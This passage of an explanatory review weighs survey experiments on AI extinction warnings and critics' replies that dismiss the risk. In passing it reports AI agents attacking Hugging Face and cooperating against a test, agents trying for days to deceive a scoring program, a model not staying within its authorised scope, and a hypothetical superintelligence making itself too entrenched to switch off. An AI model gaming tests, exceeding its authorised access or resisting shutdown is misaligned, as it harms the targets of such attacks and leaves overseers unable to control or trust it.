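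The human terms made little or no difference to people's answers, but the Doomsday packet changed them substantially and led people to describe AI in more human terms themselves. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Bayes factors can therefore support the claim that an effect is absent or small, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect. The Doomsday result is also a useful check because it shows that a single reading session was enough to change people's answers.

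This is good evidence that replacing "thinks" with "processes" in an article won't make its readers noticeably calmer. It is weaker evidence about the comparisons campaigners use, such as calling AI a new species or humanity's child, because these suggest a whole story and Hou and colleagues changed only individual words and phrases. Most people have also heard for years that computers think, so reading eight more pages of such language may have no further effect. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure could have an effect.

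The Doomsday packet differed from the others in its subject and tone as well as its conclusion, so nobody can tell which of the three changed people's minds. Hou and colleagues chose explicit warnings partly because earlier work by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that framing AI as a risk can shape how people see it. The packets' readers were also unusually attentive, whereas most people who come across a warning about AI are scrolling past it. Hou and colleagues paid the readers $16.50 each and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

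### Which warnings make people act?

Campaigners want to change what people do as well as how they answer surveys. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to see which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death and defend themselves against them. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid self-improvement by AI feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. As further evidence, the researchers point out that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August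 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

The explanation about death has the weakest support. It relies on terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic findings. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, the film *The Day After* (1983), which showed a nuclear war and, they say, influenced opinion and policy. They respond that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. That response is reasonable, but it supports the explanation about personal experience rather than the one about death.

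These researchers are also advocates. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they argue in their paper that somebody needs to mobilise the public so that governments will regulate AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they don't seem to have wanted the extinction message to fail. But they were looking for a message that moves people, and their test doesn't show which danger is greatest.

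They campaign on jobs and children, hoping that the resulting demand for regulation will also reduce the larger risks. This might work, since a law requiring independent safety tests could cover both kinds of risk. But it could also produce a law that keeps teenagers off chatbots without restricting the development of superintelligence.

Events in autumn 2026 count against their strongest claim, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone drew a huge number of views. Views don't show that people mobilised, though, and the warning was helped by a recent attack by real AI agents and by the support of Coxon's colleagues, neither of which a message test can reproduce. The test's results do match what people say in their own words, since jobs were also among the leading worries in the Slingshot interviews.

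### An evening at Harvard

The most quoted figure on how far an argument can persuade people comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), in which one talk raised an audience's median estimate of the danger from 50 to 70 per cent. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Both men wrote the study, so Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

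Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question was conditional on companies proceeding "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes a high answer more reasonable. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times.

The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent partly because of the way answers were recorded. People chose one of seven bands, such as 40 to 60 per cent or 60 to 80, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its band. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, so it could only stay the same or move by whole bands. The average, which takes everyone's answer into account, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

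| Had heard or read about the topic before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, newcomers to the topic and people who knew it well gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with Kestin's counterarguments. The experts may also have already heard the arguments and made up their minds, and two people out of ten is very little evidence for any explanation.

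Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but newcomers would also be expected to gain confidence after hearing any fluent speaker on an unfamiliar subject. No second audience heard a sceptic, so nobody can tell whether this argument persuaded the newcomers or they would have moved towards any speaker's view.

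The audience was unrepresentative of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70 per cent of American voters had agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 only about 40 per cent of Harvard's own undergraduates had. The audience's first median estimate was ten times the one AI researchers had given in 2023 to a similar question without the assumption about companies. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are already interested in the subject, and about half of those who came didn't complete both surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that some may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk.

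### Does the change last?

Hou and colleagues asked their final questions right after the reading, and Kestin and Soares asked theirs as the event ended. Both results therefore show that people's answers can change within an hour, but not whether the new answers would last a month, once people had heard the other side or forgotten the reading or event. To find out, researchers would have to contact the same people again, ideally after showing some of them a reply.

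Long-running polls are a rough substitute. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
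| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in about eight months. The first survey took place two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and by the second, millions of people had tried it and both open letters of 2023 had appeared, so nobody can separate the effect of the letters from that of the product. Concern has hardly changed in the three years since, despite further warnings, new books and better models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new warning permanently persuades part of its audience. But the survey question is about daily life, so people could have grown more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

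Quinnipiac's surveys come closer to testing whether the events of 2026 changed public opinion. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned between its March and September polls, but the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little. This question also isn't about extinction, and two surveys by one pollster can't rule out a temporary change between them.

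Answers to other survey questions have changed. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026. Rutgers University found that the share who are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Both changes fit the finding by Trippenbach and colleagues that people care more about jobs than about extinction, though people may be angry about AI for many other reasons.

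American opinion is also a poor guide to opinion in other countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. South Koreans use AI and read about it a great deal, so familiarity with AI doesn't by itself make people fear it.

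## Replies that reject the whole argument

Some critics reject the whole debate instead of disputing a step of the argument. They call it a distraction from real problems, a sales pitch or an old story that keeps coming back. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology differs from these replies because it makes claims about how AI will develop and spread.

### Distraction from present harms

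In 2023 the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The best case for this reply is that attention is scarce, so a parliament that spends time on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software or faked videos.

The present harms of AI can be extremely serious. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to write about the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo, and American planes had taken off to support boarding the ship before officials noticed the mistake. The danger arose because people trusted a faulty machine, and it didn't require one superior to humans.

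The reply assumes that talk of extinction takes attention away from problems like this, rather than from sport or tax policy, and that these present problems deserve the attention more. Even if both were true, this would be a reason to change the subject, not to think that machines will never replace us. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answers the *Nature* editorial with a rule of risk management that his title sums up: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

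Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

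Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
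| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, if they happen (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the first row and the +0.18 below them remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The only result that looks like distraction, the drop of 0.42, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. People in every group of that study also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

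This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget about bias and job losses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Ratings are a poor test of whether attention is limited, because someone can rate every danger 9 out of 10 but have little time to write to her representative about them. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than several years of news coverage. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

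### Lawmakers and funders

A parliament can neglect present harms even if voters worry about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open whether it holds for institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

Critics can point to some large sums and prominent laws. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk, and that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political energy in America, Britain and the European Union "clusters around future, speculative systems", though it concedes that the EU's AI Act is also meant to regulate present harms.

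The opposing evidence is about as strong. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025; final version in *Ethics and Information Technology*, 2026), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues point out that California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills about deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53 per cent of what members said about threats. The study covers only those debates, so it can't show how much time the parliaments gave to extinction.

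In Africa, by contrast, longer-term risks may be the neglected ones. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) reports that harms such as election disinformation are increasingly documented, while longer-term risks, including the concentration of power and dependence on foreign infrastructure, are less visible in policy debates. These risks are closer to gradual disempowerment than to extinction, and a government that took the *Nature* editorial literally might delay addressing them even longer.

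Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence for distraction is weak. They admit some trade-offs. A developer worried about present harms may want to spend money on removing bias from training data, which someone worried about extinction may consider useless. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer. But the $600 million distracts from present harms only if the donor would otherwise have spent it on them, and nobody has shown that.

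### A sales pitch

One reply is that AI companies warn about their product as a form of marketing, because the warning makes it sound all-powerful. Richard Seymour argues in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that a machine that could destroy everyone also sounds worth a huge investment.

Kayser-Bril (2026) gives a political version of this reply in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives do something new by moving attention from present harms to future ones, which makes the present ones seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He notes that Ursula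 von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and pushed a few months later to weaken the AI Act. In a debate advertised on the blog seemorerocks, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury adds a third motive, saying that companies use the fear of rogue machines to escape responsibility.

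These are reasonable suspicions, but Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Von der Leyen may have wanted a weaker law because she feared that Europe would fall behind. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. They go too far in saying there is no evidence that such talk increases investment, since Altman says Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

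The claim that the warnings are marketing also fits poorly with people who lose by speaking out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely. Swoboda and colleagues report that in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted such warnings as advertising would be unlikely to try to prevent them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the warnings of September 2026 threatened the companies' revenue and plans to sell shares to the public, so if they were marketing, they were "a massive failure". But Big Technology also notes that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances and book deals.

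Companies have also been cautious at their own expense. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Such decisions cost a company more than a press release does, so they are better evidence of sincerity. But after the attack on Hugging Face, fear of lawsuits would explain these decisions about as well as fear of extinction.

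Proof that companies issue the warning because it sells wouldn't show that the warning is false. Suppose someone thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If companies would issue it nine times in ten when it is true and three times in ten when it is false, hearing it should raise her estimate to 25 per cent. If they would issue it nine times in ten either way, the warning is worthless as evidence, and her estimate should stay at 10 per cent rather than fall.

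It also doesn't weaken the other evidence. Butler, Turing and Good had no AI products to sell, and outside investigators read what OpenAI's agents wrote. Even Gary Marcus didn't reject all of Jacob Coxon's warning. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but gave a disconcerting and plausible account of how people at the two companies think.

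### Doubt can pay too

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that people might use scepticism about superintelligence as tobacco companies had used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. Large corporations were working on the technology and had money to lose from regulation. They could draw on plenty of existing honest scepticism, and the doubts would be hard to settle because nobody had built a superintelligence.

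Baum found only hints that this was happening. Some technology executives had dismissed the risk while their companies were under political pressure. Academics had a different reason for playing it down, as many didn't want anyone making grand claims about AI again after earlier promises had failed. The British research council had slashed its AI funding after a critical report in 1973. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right.

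Kayser-Bril describes executives exaggerating the danger, which is almost the opposite of the denial Baum feared. Both can happen at once, because companies have different interests. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that present problems with AI deserved full attention and that many predictions about its future were speculative. This is the distraction reply, made by a company that was spending heavily on AI. Anyone who rejects Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should reject Meta's reassurances for the same reason.

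### Fiction and religion

Another reply is that the fear comes from films. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, reports that most participants thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. One participant observed that a scenario that is easy to tell isn't necessarily where the greatest risk lies. This is a good point, because people tend to overrate dangers they can picture.

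To refute the argument, critics would have to show that it has no support apart from the stories, and they can't do that by pointing to where it came from. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine and, in a 1914 novel, atomic bombs, and physicists had to work out which was possible. Someone whose only reason to expect a robot uprising is having seen one in a film should probably drop the belief. But the reasoning about the robot that fetches coffee doesn't depend on any film.

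Price's essay cites a 2023 Washington Post article in which critics said the claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". The parallels include an all-powerful being, a day of judgement, a small group who saw it coming, and eternal life for those who can upload themselves.

The resemblance is weak evidence, however, because climate scientists also foresee disaster and ask people to give things up. It would count more heavily against the belief if its supporters held it regardless of evidence, or if doubters had to leave the group. Some supporters may well ignore evidence, but others have published forecasts with dates, and Yudkowsky withdrew an early one of his. Group pressure is a good reason to listen to outsiders, but they still have to examine the argument.

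### A prophecy that keeps failing

Technology leaders and companies have certainly been wrong before. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, lists failed predictions, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to get rid of spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast, made fifteen years ago, that there would be a man on Mars within ten. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous, then released it without any disaster.

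Most of Jones's examples are promises that were too optimistic. They suggest that technology executives expect things too early, which is a good reason to distrust their dates for superintelligence. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would be dangerous. GPT-2 is a better example of a false alarm, but OpenAI was worried about mass-produced fake text, not extinction. In April 2026, the Straits Times column treated Anthropic's warning about Mythos, a model that was good at finding software flaws, as another false alarm, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

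El Louadi makes the scholarly version of this reply, arguing that after 60 years without self-improving machines or "strategic misalignment", people should update towards scepticism. How far they should update depends on when the danger could have begun. Suppose someone gives even odds to two theories, one in which AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and one in which it has none. If the danger began in 1965, 60 years without a catastrophe should lower her confidence in the first theory from 50 to about 35 per cent. If it began only two years ago, when machines became able to do some AI research, her confidence should fall only to 49.5 per cent.

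A prediction of extinction also can't build up a record of success, because nobody would be left to record it. It is fairer to judge the smaller predictions about what would happen first. El Louadi listed strategic misalignment as something nobody had observed in 2025. Agents that spend days trying to deceive a scoring program may or may not count as an example, depending on the definition, but they are much closer to one than anything he had to consider. He acknowledges that his data don't rule out a later acceleration.

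Jones's title comes from the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The villagers had good reason to stop trusting the boy, but a wolf did eventually come, and they would have kept their sheep if someone else had been watching the flock.

### The argument from human frailty

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstruct two arguments that critics usually make in interviews and newspaper articles. They collected the pieces from several people, so no single critic necessarily accepts every step. The first is that careless, ignorant or malicious people are the real danger:

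1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people fail in some way, for instance by believing the hype, giving bad instructions or misusing a system.
2. So reducing these human failings would reduce the risk.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI would shrink if people behaved better. But they reject the argument's last step, because a society can work on both problems. It may also have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings are dangerous.

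They also doubt the first step. Several research groups might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender could reply that combining them carelessly is also a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the first step is true of every technology and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. People may also be unable to overcome their limitations well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that leading experts on at least one side must be badly wrong.

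The attack on Hugging Face shows both the appeal and the weakness of this argument. Better engineering would probably have prevented it, but an engineer who had never considered that hundreds of agents might cooperate against a test would not have known what to guard against.

### Checkpoints for intervention

The other reconstructed argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop before a machine can destroy it. Steven Pinker says that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would need people, as people need plants for oxygen, until somebody had automated the entire economy. They also argued that people could refuse to give it access to weapons. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you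 think humans would notice this happening?" and expected them to switch the computers off.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those that come before somebody builds a superintelligence and those that come after. They don't think the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks and make itself so useful to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos.

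Their reply is partly circular, because they infer from the definition of superintelligence that it would get around every obstacle. However much money a machine makes by trading, it still can't use that money to get a chip factory that runs without staff within a week. But Schmidt's confidence looks misplaced too, since OpenAI learned about its own agents' attack from the victim.

The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either, because new abilities often surprise developers and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The pauses of 2026 are slightly encouraging, because they show that a company will stop some work after an alarming incident. But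 OpenAI chose its own terms, and its competitors were free to continue.

The argument also doesn't contradict most of the people it is supposed to answer. It concludes that humanity can prevent a catastrophe. The campaigners who asked for a pause also believe this, or they wouldn't have asked, but they fear that people won't stop at the checkpoints. Pinker's advice not to build the machine is nearly the same as the demand in the 2025 superintelligence statement.

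### What the academic papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the research itself. In *AI going rogue?* they review 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, chosen from 233 that they found in two large databases in September 2024. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, looking for what it assumed without saying so. They found several common assumptions:

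- **A contest with humans.** Many papers treat AI as a rival and take victories at games and benchmarks as evidence of general ability.
- **Minds from computing power.** A considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and many of these expect such qualities to emerge as the software gets better. Bareis and colleagues describe this confidence as almost messianic.
- **A future that people can calculate.** Estimates and thresholds are very widespread. One author proposes 5 per cent as an acceptable level of risk, for example. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make authors look like experts on something nobody can know.
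- **A sudden arrival.** Some papers expect superintelligence to appear with hardly any warning, which leaves only a short time to act.
- **AI without a world around it.** Almost none discuss the chips, money, electricity, companies and politics that AI depends on.

The last finding is the most damaging, because a forecast that leaves out who pays for the data centres also leaves out most of the ways it could fail. Bareis and colleagues name few exceptions, one of which is Thorstad's paper on the singularity.

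Relying on machine sentience weakens a paper, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't need that assumption. The review by Bareis and colleagues covers only indexed journal articles and, as they acknowledge, largely leaves out the preprints, books and blogs where much of the debate takes place. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is almost entirely about economics, states and culture, appeared after their search.

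Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and that policymakers shouldn't give them priority. This doesn't follow from their findings. They say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are, and a careless paper in favour of a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. Their account of politics is also weak in places. They say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, though they also call Andreessen an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

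Their advice on reading such papers is better than their conclusion. They suggest asking whether the authors treat humans and machines as equivalent, what would count as proof that people had lost control, whether the forecast mentions infrastructure and ownership, and whether anyone involved gains from the attention. Nearly all of these questions also apply to a paper predicting that AI will stay under control.
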